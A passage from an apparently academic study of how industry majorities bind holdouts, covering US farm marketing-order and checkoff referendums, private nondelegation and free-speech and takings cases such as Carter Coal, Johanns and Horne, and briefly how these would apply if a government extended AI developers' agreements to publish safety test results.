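Growers approve an order if at least two-thirds of those voting favour it, or if those in favour produced at least two-thirds of the volume represented in the vote. For California citrus, the threshold for voters rises to three-fourths, but the threshold for volume stays at two-thirds.

Growers who do not vote are left out of both counts. California's agriculture department recorded a turnout of 61.81 per cent of eligible producers in a state referendum on the milk quota plan (CDFA, 2025). At that turnout, a bare two-thirds majority in a federal vote would represent about 41 per cent of eligible producers.

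Voters must have been producers both at the time of the referendum and during a "representative period" that the Secretary selects. For the 2024 milk vote, that period was January 2024, although USDA did not publish the final decision until December. A farmer who started producing milk in February therefore had no vote on the new price formulas.

For fruit, vegetables and nuts, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for the Conduct of Referenda in Connection With Marketing Orders* defines producers by how they come to own the crop. A landowner who takes part of the crop as rent can vote, and so can the tenant, but a landowner who takes only cash rent cannot. Each producer has one vote in the count by number of producers, whatever the size of the farm.

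Some votes exclude very small growers. To vote on the pecan order in 2026, growers needed either to have averaged at least 50,000 pounds of production over four years or to have at least 30 acres of pecans (USDA, 2026). Growers below both limits sell in the same regulated market but cannot vote on whether the order continues.

### Winning by volume and losing by headcount

Suppose 70 growers vote on an order. Ten large growers produced 7,000 tonnes each and 60 small ones produced 500 tonnes each, for a total of 100,000 tonnes. If only the large growers vote in favour, they can approve the order against the wishes of all the others because they produced 70 per cent of the crop, even though they are only 14 per cent of the voters. The small growers could also approve it alone, since they are 86 per cent of the voters, despite having produced only 30 per cent of the crop.

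The threshold is higher than in Switzerland's double test for labour agreements, but growers have to meet it only by number or by volume, not both. Small growers who are numerous enough, or large growers who produce enough of the crop, can therefore obtain an order that all the others oppose.

In 2021, 63 per cent of the pecan growers who voted wanted to keep their federal marketing order, according to USDA's *Pecan Producers Vote to Continue their Federal Marketing Order* (2021). That was short of two-thirds, but the order continued because those growers had produced 71 per cent of the volume represented in the vote.

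Larger growers also gave more support in other recent votes. USDA's *Tart Cherry Growers and Processors Vote to Continue the Federal Marketing Order* (2026) reports that growers voted in spring 2026 to continue their order, with 62.7 per cent in favour by number and 75.3 per cent by volume. The higher share by volume means that the average supporter grew more cherries than the average opponent. Processors voted separately and showed the opposite pattern, with 69.6 per cent in favour by number and 65.6 per cent by volume.

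In January 2026, California raisin growers approved four amendments to their order, each with a larger share of the vote by volume than by number of growers. The closest vote by number was on ending separate nominations to the industry's committee for independent growers and members of small co-operatives. This amendment received 67.5 per cent by number, just over two-thirds, and 81.65 per cent by volume (USDA, 2026). Even if a few more independent growers had voted against it, it would have passed by volume.

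### How one co-operative can decide the result

A farmers' co-operative can cast a bloc vote for all its members. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must treat the co-operative's decision as that of every member, so the vote counts towards both the number of producers and the volume they produce. Neither the statute nor the referendum rules for fruit, vegetables and nuts require the co-operative to ask its members first.

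Suppose 200 growers produce 100,000 tonnes between them. A co-operative whose 120 members produce 55,000 tonnes casts a bloc vote for an order that the other 80 growers oppose. The result depends on how many of those 80 vote.

| Independent growers voting | Co-operative's share by number | Co-operative's share by volume | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All 80, with 45,000 tonnes | 60% | 55% | Fails |
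| 40, with 22,500 tonnes | 75% | 71% | Passes |

Low turnout reduces only the independents' vote, because the bloc vote counts all the co-operative's members. The bloc vote also hides disagreement among those members. If 50 of the 120 members opposed the order, everyone voted individually and only 40 independents took part, the order would have 70 of 160 votes, or 44 per cent. If the members' farms were of equal size, it would have 41 per cent of the volume and would fail on both votes and volume.

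In 2018, California's dairy farmers voted on whether to join the federal milk system. Three co-operatives, California Dairies, Dairy Farmers of America and Land O'Lakes, cast bloc votes in favour. Farm Progress (2018) puts their combined share at about 70 per cent of the state's milk, and Dairy Herd Management's *California Milk Order Vote Likely Passes with Major Coops' Support* puts it at 75 per cent of the state's dairy producers. If those figures also held among eligible voters, the other farmers could not have stopped the order.

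The same co-operatives had requested the hearing and also processed milk, so they could propose the order, approve it on their members' behalf and be among the handlers it regulated. In such cases, the distinction between producers who vote and handlers who must comply is a poor guide to who controls the outcome.

Dutch labour law also treats membership of an association as consent. But an employer usually knows that its association negotiates pay, while a farmer may join a co-operative mainly to sell milk. Co-operative membership is therefore weaker evidence that a farmer wants a particular marketing order.

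### Ending or amending an order

The test for ending an order differs from the test for introducing one. The Secretary must terminate an order at the end of the marketing period if a majority of producers favour termination and that majority produced more than half of the volume. In the example with 70 growers, the ten large ones could introduce an order by volume, and the 60 small ones could not force its termination. The large growers likewise could not force the termination of an order that the small ones had introduced by number.

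The statute's rule of counting only the votes cast applies to approval for issuing an order, so, read literally, the statute requires a majority of all producers, not just of those who vote, to force termination. The Secretary must also end or suspend an order that no longer serves the Act's policy, even if growers want to keep it.

Some orders require regular votes on whether to continue. The almond and pecan orders need two-thirds support, by number of producers or by volume, while the tart cherry and Walla Walla onion orders need a majority by either measure. Support among almond growers was 90.5 per cent by number in December 2024, according to USDA's *Almond Producers Vote to Continue the Federal Marketing Order* (2025). USDA's *Walla Walla Sweet Onion Producers Vote to Continue the Federal Marketing Order* (2026) reports unanimous support among the onion growers who voted.

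Losing such a vote does not necessarily end an order. For the pecan vote scheduled from 6 July to 3 August 2026, USDA promised only to "consider" termination if support was below two-thirds by both counts. USDA can also postpone a vote, as it did in May 2026 when it temporarily suspended the continuance referendum required for South Texas onions (USDA 2026).

Milk farmers have another reason to vote yes. When USDA amends a milk order, farmers vote on the whole amended order, and rejecting it leads to the order's termination. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's main farm lobby, argues in *Background on a 'No' Vote Terminating an FMMO* (2019) that this rule has limited efforts to change the system.

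The 2024 milk vote covered several changes, including a new formula for drinking milk and new allowances for manufacturing costs, which reduce the minimum prices that farmers receive. Unlike the raisin growers, dairy farmers could not accept one change and reject another. All 11 referendums reached the two-thirds threshold, according to USDA's *Milk in the Northeast and Other Marketing Areas; Uniform Pricing Formula Provisions* (2025), but USDA's announcement gave no percentages. Some farmers may have voted yes only because they preferred the new formulas to having no order.

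### Different tests for promotion programmes

Promotion programmes, known as checkoffs, charge an industry a compulsory levy to pay for advertising and research. The businesses that pay the levy, including importers in some programmes, can usually vote on it. The voters and the parties bound therefore overlap more than they do under a marketing order. In the honey programme, for instance, handlers can vote only if they have to pay the levy.

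Congress set different approval tests for different products. Under the U.S. Code's *Referendum among egg producers*, an egg programme needs approval from two-thirds of voters, or from a simple majority if that majority produced at least two-thirds of the eggs. For Hass avocados, the U.S. Code's *7 USC 7805* requires only a simple majority of votes cast, with one vote for each producer or importer. For honey, the U.S. Code's *7 USC 4611* requires a majority of voters, and that majority must account for at least half of the quantity represented in the vote.

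The table applies these tests to the invented industry of 70 growers, assuming that they all vote and there are no importers.

| Growers in favour | By number | By volume | Marketing order | Egg test | Avocado test | Honey test |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large | 14% | 70% | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 60 small | 86% | 30% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5 large and 40 small | 64% | 55% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

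Only the marketing-order test lets ten growers decide for 70. The honey test guards against domination by either group, but it is not always harder to pass. In the last row, support is broad enough to pass the honey test but falls short of two-thirds by either measure.

The pecan industry has both a marketing order and a checkoff. In 2024 the checkoff needed a simple majority of voting producers and importers to continue and received 74.89 per cent (Perishable News, *Pecan Industry Votes to Continue Research and Promotion Program*, 2024). In July 2026, 58 per cent of voting producers and importers voted to keep the blueberry programme (Espinoza Gutiérrez, *Blueberry industry votes to continue USHBC*, 2026). That share would fall short of the two-thirds by number that some marketing orders require.

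Opponents can sometimes force a vote. For Hass avocados, 30 per cent of those who pay the levy can demand a referendum once three years have passed since the programme's approval, and a simple majority can then end the programme. Milk orders can also include promotion programmes, but the statute lets a farmer who does not want to support one demand a refund without having to defeat it in a referendum.

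Manufacturers and importers voted in July 2025 against continuing the paper and packaging programme, which had promoted those products since 2014, so USDA terminated it on 9 March 2026 (USDA, 2026).

### The EU's test for producer organisations

Article 164 of EU Regulation 1308/2013 is closer to extension in labour law. At the request of a recognised producer organisation, a member state may make some of the organisation's rules binding for a limited time on non-member businesses in the same area. The organisation must account for at least two-thirds of the volume, or 60 per cent in fruit and vegetables, and for more than half of the producers. Neither the ten large growers nor the 60 small ones could meet this test alone. Interbranch organisations, which bring growers together with processors or traders, must meet only the volume requirement, so their rules can bind producers in an area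 where most have not joined.

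## When US courts let a majority of an industry bind the rest

A two-thirds vote of fruit growers can bring a marketing order into force even if every handler it binds objects. Yet in 1936 the US Supreme Court refused to let coal companies with more than two-thirds of national output help set working hours for their competitors. The difference depends on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to private parties. No clause of the Constitution states this rule. In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, derived it from the clauses that give legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President. Other rulings also rely on the guarantee of due process.

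### The industry codes of 1933

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" and submit them to the President. Once he approved a code, it bound every firm in the trade, and breaking it was a crime. As the Supreme Court later recounted, the President first had to find that the associations were "truly representative" and did not unfairly restrict membership, and that the code was not designed to promote monopolies or oppress small firms. The Act set no required percentage of support, so he had even more freedom to judge it than a Dutch minister has in judging an "important majority". He could also impose a code that no association had requested.

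The Schechter brothers ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A jury convicted them of breaking New York's live-poultry code, which set a 40-hour week, a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour and rules on how customers could choose their birds. In Schechter Poultry (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. The government had argued that the industry's part in writing the codes helped justify them. The Court replied that Congress could not give trade associations its power to make laws.

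But the President could reject or change what the associations proposed. The Act failed mainly because Congress had given him almost no guidance on what a code should contain. (The Court also held that the brothers' local sales were outside Congress's power over interstate commerce.) Official approval is therefore not enough unless Congress supplies what courts call an "intelligible principle" to guide the official's decision. Replacing "truly representative" with a numerical threshold would not have solved this problem, because it would have measured support for a code without limiting its content.

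### Two-thirds of the coal

Three months later, Congress passed a coal act with exact thresholds. Maximum hours bound every member of the coal code if producers of more than two-thirds of the previous year's national tonnage agreed on them with representatives of more than half of the mine workers. Minimum wages worked in much the same way within each district, requiring the same two-thirds share of tonnage and a majority of the miners.

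Membership of the code was voluntary in name only. The act taxed coal at 15 per cent of its sale price but credited members with 90 per cent of their tax. On a ton sold for $2, a non-member paid 30 cents in tax and a member paid 3 cents.

Suppose three companies mine 7 million of a district's 10 million tons, and 40 small mines produce the rest. If the three companies agree on a wage with a union that represents 5,500 of the district's 10,000 miners, the 40 small mines have to pay it too. Counting tonnage also gave more weight to mechanised mines, which, like Firm A in the chair example, had less to lose from a higher wage.

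A shareholder sued the Carter Coal Company to stop it from joining the code. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Justice George Sutherland called the labour provisions "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because they gave power to private persons whose interests were often opposed to those of the firms they regulated. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes disagreed with other parts of the ruling but agreed that producers and workers could not make rules for those outside their agreement.

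The shares required were higher than the 60 per cent that always suffices in the Netherlands, and the act measured support among both producers and miners. Nothing in the Court's reasoning suggests that three-quarters or nine-tenths would have been enough. The producers and the union wrote the terms, which became binding without an official's approval. Among the labour systems described earlier, Finland's, which has no public interest test, is the closest.

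The Court also held that Congress had no power over working conditions in mines. It soon abandoned that view, but judges still cite its objection to private lawmaking.

### When a vote is only a condition

In Currin v. Wallace (1939), the Court upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture require inspection of all tobacco sold at a particular auction market if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. Warehouse operators and auctioneers in Oxford, North Carolina, argued that this gave growers the power to make law. The Court answered that Congress had made the regulation itself and had set the conditions for applying it, including a favourable vote. Growers could accept or refuse inspection at their market but could not write the rules.

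Later that year, in United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative, the Court applied the same reasoning to a New York milk order under the 1937 farm marketing law. It assumed that Congress could have put the order into effect without anyone's approval, so requiring producers to approve it only limited when the government could use its power and did not give producers a power to legislate.

The objection partly survives this argument, since a handler may still be bound only because other businesses voted yes, possibly for selfish reasons. In 1928 the Court had struck down a Seattle ordinance under which a charity could build a home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented. The city had written that rule, and the neighbours' consent was formally just a condition. In Currin, the Court distinguished the Seattle case by saying that neighbours,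 rather than the legislature, had banned a harmless use of property. But growers who vote for inspection also restrict what a warehouse may do.

A better reason for treating the cases differently is that an official made a decision before the farmers voted. The Secretary chose the tobacco markets, and for the milk order he held a hearing and made findings on the evidence. In Seattle, the neighbours' refusal blocked the home without anyone having to judge whether it would do harm.

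In Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins (1940), the Supreme Court considered the 1937 law that replaced the failed coal act. Under the new law, boards of producers only proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or modify them. A producer that stayed out of the code faced a tax of 19.5 per cent. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, found no unlawful delegation, because the producers worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

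Congress had dropped the earlier act's clauses on wages and hours instead of putting an official in charge of them. The Court therefore never decided whether a wage agreement like the one in Carter Coal would have been constitutional with official approval.

As a working rule, private parties may vote on whether a rule the government has written or adopted takes effect, and they may draft rules for officials who are free to reject or change them, but they may not have the final say over what the rules contain. One appeals court went further in 2013 and held that a private body could not share regulatory power equally with an agency. That case involved Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and the Supreme Court set the decision aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government.

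### An official who nearly always approves

Under this rule, an official's approval can make an otherwise unlawful industry proposal lawful. If the official approves almost everything, it is unclear what the approval adds.

The most important recent ruling is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025). US telecoms carriers pay every quarter into a fund that subsidises services for rural and poor customers. A private company projects the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set the share of revenue that carriers must contribute. Under the FCC's rules, the projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing within 14 days. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, struck down the arrangement, partly because the FCC hardly ever changed the projections and the court doubted that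 it really controlled them.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they had any legal effect. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". The Court held that an agency may use private recommendations as long as it keeps the power to decide.

On this view, approval can be meaningful even if the agency rarely refuses it. The proposals may need little correction, or the private body may adjust them in advance because it knows the agency can refuse. Approval also makes a public official answerable for the result. French officials also seldom refuse, but they often correct agreements, so the refusal rate alone would understate their influence.

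The opposing view is that the industry makes the real decision when the official reviewing it lacks the time, knowledge or will to disagree. The Consumers' Research case does little to rebut this, because checking a calculation is much easier than judging whether a wage or a safety rule is reasonable. An agency can approve a calculation every quarter without giving up any choice of policy, but if it approves every wage scale it receives, the bargaining parties are in practice setting the policy.

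Courts differ on how much proof of real government supervision they require. Germany's Federal Labour Court invalidated extensions because the ministry's leadership had not dealt with them. American judges mostly ask whether an agency has the power to intervene, and the Sixth Circuit held that the outcome does not depend on whether the agency is strict or lenient. The American test is easier to apply because a court only has to read the statute, but it gives little protection to a firm whose objections the agency never seriously considers. The German requirement protects better against routine approval, though the construction-fund cases show that a forgotten signature can cause major disruption.

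### Private rules for horse racing

In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that this arrangement put the private body above the agency. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and the appeals courts that have considered the amended statute have accepted the Authority's role in rulemaking.

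The horseshoe dispute matters for extension because the Dutch labour ministry also leaves an agreement's content to the parties. An American statute that let an agency check only an agreement's support and legality would have the defect that the Fifth Circuit found in 2022. Letting the agency refuse an agreement on policy grounds would help, and letting it rewrite the terms would be safer still, but then the government would no longer be extending what the parties agreed.

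The courts still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the Authority's enforcement powers remain unconstitutional. The Authority and its contractor can investigate, search premises, issue subpoenas and impose fines without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but by then the private investigators have done most of what Duncan regards as enforcement. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later.

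One veterinarian still had two buckets of a substance in his trailer two weeks after a ban on it began. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. Penalties take effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends them.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It stressed that the FTC can review every sanction afresh and could make a rule requiring its permission before any enforcement action. The Authority had itself proposed a rule requiring FTC approval for subpoenas and lawsuits. Duncan replied that an agency cannot use a rule to change how Congress divided powers in the statute.

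Part of the disagreement concerns the kind of case. Oklahoma and the other challengers asked the Sixth Circuit to strike down the enforcement provisions in all circumstances, and the judges refused because some uses would clearly be lawful. They still allowed for the possibility that a firm could challenge a particular action. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for a brokerage in such a case. It held that FINRA, the private body that polices US securities brokers, could not expel the brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a chance to review the decision, because the brokerage might close before a later review.

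Duncan thinks FINRA is under tighter control than the horse-racing Authority. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules and remove FINRA's directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. A private fund that only collects a charge is easier to defend because courts have let private bodies collect fees, as the Sixth Circuit notes.

The racing associations also argued that the statute let self-interested people regulate their competitors, as the coal act had done, but the Fifth Circuit rejected this claim. The statute reserves five of the Authority's nine board seats for people from outside the industry and bars anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers from the board. The challengers offered board members' biographies but no evidence that the members stood to gain. An industry body run by its largest firms could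 not use the same defence and would have to rely more heavily on the agency overseeing it.

Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The other side had until 28 August to respond, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Supreme Court had also sent a horse-racing case back to a third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, which had yet to rule again. The law firm Jones Walker thought the existing conflict already made Supreme Court review likely. The justices may not all want to keep a separate rule against private delegation. In Consumers' Research, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted whether such a rule was viable at all, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

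## Holdouts' suits over compelled advertising and surrendered crops

A firm that cannot show an industry rule to be unlawful private lawmaking may still object to what the rule requires. US farm programmes have made businesses pay for advertising they disliked and hand over part of a crop for nothing, and holdouts have challenged both duties in the Supreme Court. They challenged the advertising under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the surrender of crops under the Fifth, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Both rights belong to the individual firm, so it can rely on them even if nearly all its competitors voted for the programme.

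### Tree fruit: a levy within a wider scheme

Federal marketing orders for California peaches, plums and nectarines set minimum standards for size and ripeness. They also charged handlers for inspection, research and generic advertising, which promotes a product without favouring any brand. Wileman Bros. & Elliott, which farmed about 3,000 acres of fruit, challenged both the standards and the advertising charge, according to vLex's *Wileman Bros. & Elliott, Inc. v. Espy*.

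Supermarket News reported that the objecting growers produced 17 per cent of California's peaches and nectarines and included some of the largest suppliers. They did not dispute that generic campaigns can increase sales, but wanted to spend their share of the money on their own brands. A generic campaign encourages shoppers to buy any grower's peaches, so a grower with a well-known brand has good reason to prefer advertising its own.

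In Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) upheld the advertising charge by five votes to four. The majority applied the lenient standard for economic regulation because growers could still advertise however they liked, nobody had to speak, and the money did not pay for political or ideological messages. It also presumed that peach sellers agree with the central message of peach advertisements.

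The majority found the advertising relevant to the purposes of the marketing orders, which replaced competition between growers with collective action and were exempt from antitrust law. This left it unclear whether the levy had survived because generic advertising was too harmless to raise a free-speech problem or because the orders already bound growers together in other ways.

### Mushrooms: a levy that paid only for advertising

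In 1990 Congress authorised a levy on fresh mushrooms of up to one cent a pound. A council of producers and importers proposed how to spend the money, and the Secretary of Agriculture had to approve its plans and budgets. The government's lawyers, Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues, write in *United States v. United Foods, Inc.* that the industry voted on the programme before it took effect in 1993, and that a substantial majority voted to keep it in 1998.

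United Foods, a large agricultural company in Tennessee, stopped paying the mushroom levy in 1996. It wanted to tell customers that its mushrooms were better than other producers', and objected to funding advertisements for every brand. The government argued that Wileman had settled the matter and that a voluntary levy would let some firms benefit from the advertising without paying. An industry witness had told Congress that earlier voluntary campaigns were unreliable, inefficient and inequitable.

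In June 2001 the Supreme Court struck down the levy by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that mushroom producers, unlike the fruit growers, made their own marketing decisions and had no antitrust exemption. The Court had allowed compulsory payments for speech only where people already had to associate for some other purpose. For example, a state may require lawyers to join its bar association and charge them for its work on professional ethics, but not for unrelated political campaigning. Almost all the mushroom money went on advertising, so Kennedy found no separate purpose that could justify making producers pay. He also refused to dismiss the dispute as trivial, because he saw no principled way to separate minor disagreements about a message from serious ones.

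Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that this gave the lighter programme less protection than the heavier one, since Congress could make growers pay for advertising if it also regulated what they sold, but not if it otherwise left them free. He saw no obvious connection between collective advertising and controls on price or output. The industries also differed less than the majority suggested. Underwood and colleagues pointed out that the law allowed controls on the price and quantity of tree fruit, but the orders had imposed only quality rules.

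Breyer's criticism is hard to answer on economic grounds, but the Court's rule prevents an industry majority from charging a minority for its advertising merely because it won a vote. Justice John Paul Stevens made a similar point in a separate opinion, writing that helping a company's competitors was not a sufficient reason to make the company finance advertising. He and Kennedy were the only justices who had voted to uphold the fruit levy and then voted against the mushroom levy, so the distinction they drew between the programmes decided the case.

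### Beef: advertising as government speech

The beef levy began in 1986 and charged $1 for each animal sold or imported. In May 1988 a large majority of producers voted to continue it. By the time the levy reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), it had raised more than $1 billion, much of it spent on campaigns with slogans such as "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." In the 2000 financial year the national beef board collected over $48 million and spent more than $29 million on promotion within the United States.

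Ranchers from South Dakota and Montana complained that the advertisements treated all beef as the same, which made it harder to sell American, grain-fed or certified Angus beef as superior. They had sued on other grounds, partly to force a new referendum, and added the free-speech claim after United Foods won. Their position looked strong because the lower courts considered the beef and mushroom levies identical in every important respect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Product "Check-off" Programs*, appeals courts had ruled against the beef, pork and dairy levies and rejected the argument that the government was the speaker.

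The Supreme Court upheld the levy by six votes to three, and five of the six justices accepted the argument that the advertising was the government's own speech. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that taxpayers must fund government messages they disagree with, whether the money comes from a general tax or a levy on one industry. Congress had decided that the advertising should promote beef. An industry committee designed the campaigns, but the Secretary of Agriculture appointed half its members and could dismiss any of them. Department officials attended the committee's meetings, reviewed every word of every advertisement, and rejected or rewrote some proposals.

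The government had raised the same defence for the mushroom levy, but too late for the Court to consider it. United Foods had replied that the Secretary's approval was a formality, and the Court never decided whether that was true. Three justices who had voted against the mushroom levy, Scalia, William Rehnquist and Clarence Thomas, voted to uphold the beef levy. The three dissenters in the mushroom case did too, though Ruth Bader Ginsburg rejected the government-speech theory and Breyer still preferred to treat such levies as economic regulation. The result changed because the Court considered the government-speech argument, not because producers had shown more support for beef advertising than for mushroom advertising.

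Justice David Souter, joined in dissent by Stevens and Kennedy, objected that the public could not tell that the government was speaking. Many of the advertisements carried the words "Funded by America's Beef Producers", while the government's dietary guidelines advised Americans to get most of their fat from sources other than beef. Voters who attributed the message to ranchers could not hold officials responsible for it. Scalia answered that a viewer's confusion had nothing to do with the injury of having to pay. But he left open a separate claim by any rancher who could show that viewers attributed a particular advertisement to him. Thomas wrote that such a claim would succeed.

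The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned the referendum only in a footnote to its discussion of the programme's political safeguards, adding that 10 per cent of cattle producers could request another. Its reasoning depended on officials' control of the message, so an industry vote cannot replace that control when a holdout objects to paying for speech.

### Table grapes: a looser test in California

State constitutions can protect speech more broadly than the First Amendment. In *Gerawan Farming v. Kawamura* (2004), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the state's free-speech clause applies to compulsory charges for generic farm advertising, even where *Wileman* would allow them under federal law.

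California's table-grape growers had been challenging a similar levy since the 1990s. One federal challenge was before a district court when Wileman was decided, according to Justia. In 2018 the California Supreme Court rejected a challenge under the state constitution in Delano Farms v. California Table Grape Commission. A state law had created the commission and required it to promote grapes, and the state's agriculture secretary appointed its members and could remove them. The judges held that this made the state responsible enough for the advertisements that they were government speech, even though officials did not review each one in advance as they did for beef.

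Under Delano Farms, therefore, an industry body can word its advertisements with less supervision than the federal government exercised in Johanns. The ruling also makes Souter's concern more serious, because voters may not know the state is behind the advertisements, and state officials may not have read them.

### Raisins: handing over part of the crop

The marketing order for California raisins required growers in some years to give up part of their crop. A committee of mostly growers and others in the raisin business set the share. It was 47 per cent in the 2002–03 crop year and 30 per cent in the next, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Growers normally sent their raisins to a handler, which set that share aside and paid them only for the rest.

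The committee then owned the reserve raisins. It could give them to charity or sell them outside the competitive market, for example to foreign governments, and it used most of the proceeds to subsidise handlers that exported. Growers received whatever remained. In one of the two years they received less than it had cost to grow the crop, and in the other they received nothing. The government said growers had received some payment in 42 of the 49 years in which a reserve operated.

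Marvin and Laura Horne and their family grew raisins and packed those of other growers, whom they paid in full. They refused to set any raisins aside. The government sent trucks to their premises, and the Hornes turned them away. It then fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

A holdout can earn more from a crop reserve than the growers who comply with it. Suppose a grower has 100 tonnes of raisins, which would sell for $1,000 a tonne without a reserve. The committee takes 30 tonnes from every such grower, and the price rises to $1,500. A grower that complies sells 70 tonnes for $105,000, which is $5,000 more than without the programme. A holdout that sells its whole crop earns $150,000, because the other growers' reserves have raised the price.

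Eight of the nine justices nevertheless agreed that the reserve was a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that growers lost the right to possess, use or dispose of the raisins, and that the committee gained ownership of them, even though growers might receive some of the proceeds. A limit on sales may cost a grower just as much, but the government does not automatically owe compensation for it because the grower keeps the raisins. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only dissenter on this point, could not see why growers would prefer a quota that left them with raisins they could not sell and no share of any proceeds.

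The government also argued that growers entered the raisin market voluntarily and could sell their grapes for wine instead. Roberts replied that selling produce is not a special benefit the government may withhold until a grower gives up constitutional rights.

The justices were more divided over compensation. Five held that the Hornes owed neither the fine nor the penalty, because the government had demanded raisins worth the amount of the fine without offering comparable payment. Breyer, Ginsburg and Elena Kagan wanted a lower court to consider whether the reserve had compensated growers by raising the price of the raisins they kept. In the example, the 30 reserve tonnes have a market value of $45,000. The government wanted to use the price without the programme, which would value them at $30,000. The reserve added more than that, $35,000, to the value of the other 70 tonnes, so under Breyer's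 approach the government might owe nothing.

Breyer's calculation fits the programme's economics better because it includes what growers gained from it. But a holdout may dispute the size of that gain, and under the majority's rule courts do not have to estimate what prices would have been without the reserve.

Sun-Maid Growers, a raisin co-operative, backed the government's defence of the reserve in court, and Sotomayor pointed out that producers could vote to end the programme. The Court's majority did not treat either fact as consent by the Hornes. A grower that has to give up raisins loses the same property however many of its competitors approved the rule.

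### An extended duty to publish safety information

These cases would matter if a US government extended an agreement among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Suppose several developers agree to publish their safety test results, and the government applies the agreement to one that did not sign. The government-speech defence fits this duty poorly. In Johanns it defeated an objection to paying for someone else's message, but this developer would have to publish a statement of its own. Even Souter, who wanted the beef advertisements to carry a government label, thought a label could not justify making people deliver the message themselves.

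Courts are more willing to accept compulsory statements of fact. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court applied a lenient test, under which the government may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own services if the duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a rule requiring pregnancy centres to tell clients about state services that included abortion, but said it was not questioning established health and safety warnings.

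In 2024, appeals courts reached different results on two kinds of required disclosure. In R J Reynolds v. FDA, the Fifth Circuit upheld graphic health warnings on cigarette packets as factual and uncontroversial. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied a much stricter test because it thought the reports would probably force companies to express views on contested subjects.

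A duty to publish test scores or the number of serious incidents should therefore be easier to defend than a duty to explain why a model is acceptably safe. Developers disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a holdout might have refused to sign over that disagreement. A government that could extend an agreement clause by clause, as the Dutch labour minister can, might extend the duties to publish facts and leave out any statement of shared beliefs.

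The farm cases would apply more directly to a levy that paid for joint safety reports. The levy would be less open to the objection in United Foods if it mainly funded something other than speech, such as testing. Officials could instead control the reports and defend them as government speech. That would help in court, but the reports would no longer be an industry body's independent findings, which may be the main reason to trust them.

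Safety information can also include trade secrets, which the law treats as property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could require pesticide makers to disclose health and safety data in exchange for a licence to sell their products. Roberts distinguished this from the raisin reserve, partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are "a healthy snack". A developer that needed no licence could argue that it received nothing in exchange for its secrets. But publishing test results differs from surrendering a crop because the developer keeps its model and its data. A demand for free computing time would be more like the raisin reserve.

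AI companies have begun to make both kinds of claim. In December 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. In Monsanto, the company did have a possible claim over data it had submitted while the law promised to keep them secret. This suggests that a government that wants to publish such material should tell developers what it will publish before they submit it.

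## When a government's approval protects an agreement from antitrust law

Although constitutional rights protect firms that refuse an agreement, firms that sign it can face antitrust liability, because an agreement between competitors may be illegal even before a government extends it.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification for it. Firms and customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar ban. Much of what governments extend would therefore be illegal if firms arranged it by themselves. For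 example, raisin growers who jointly withhold part of their crop are limiting output.

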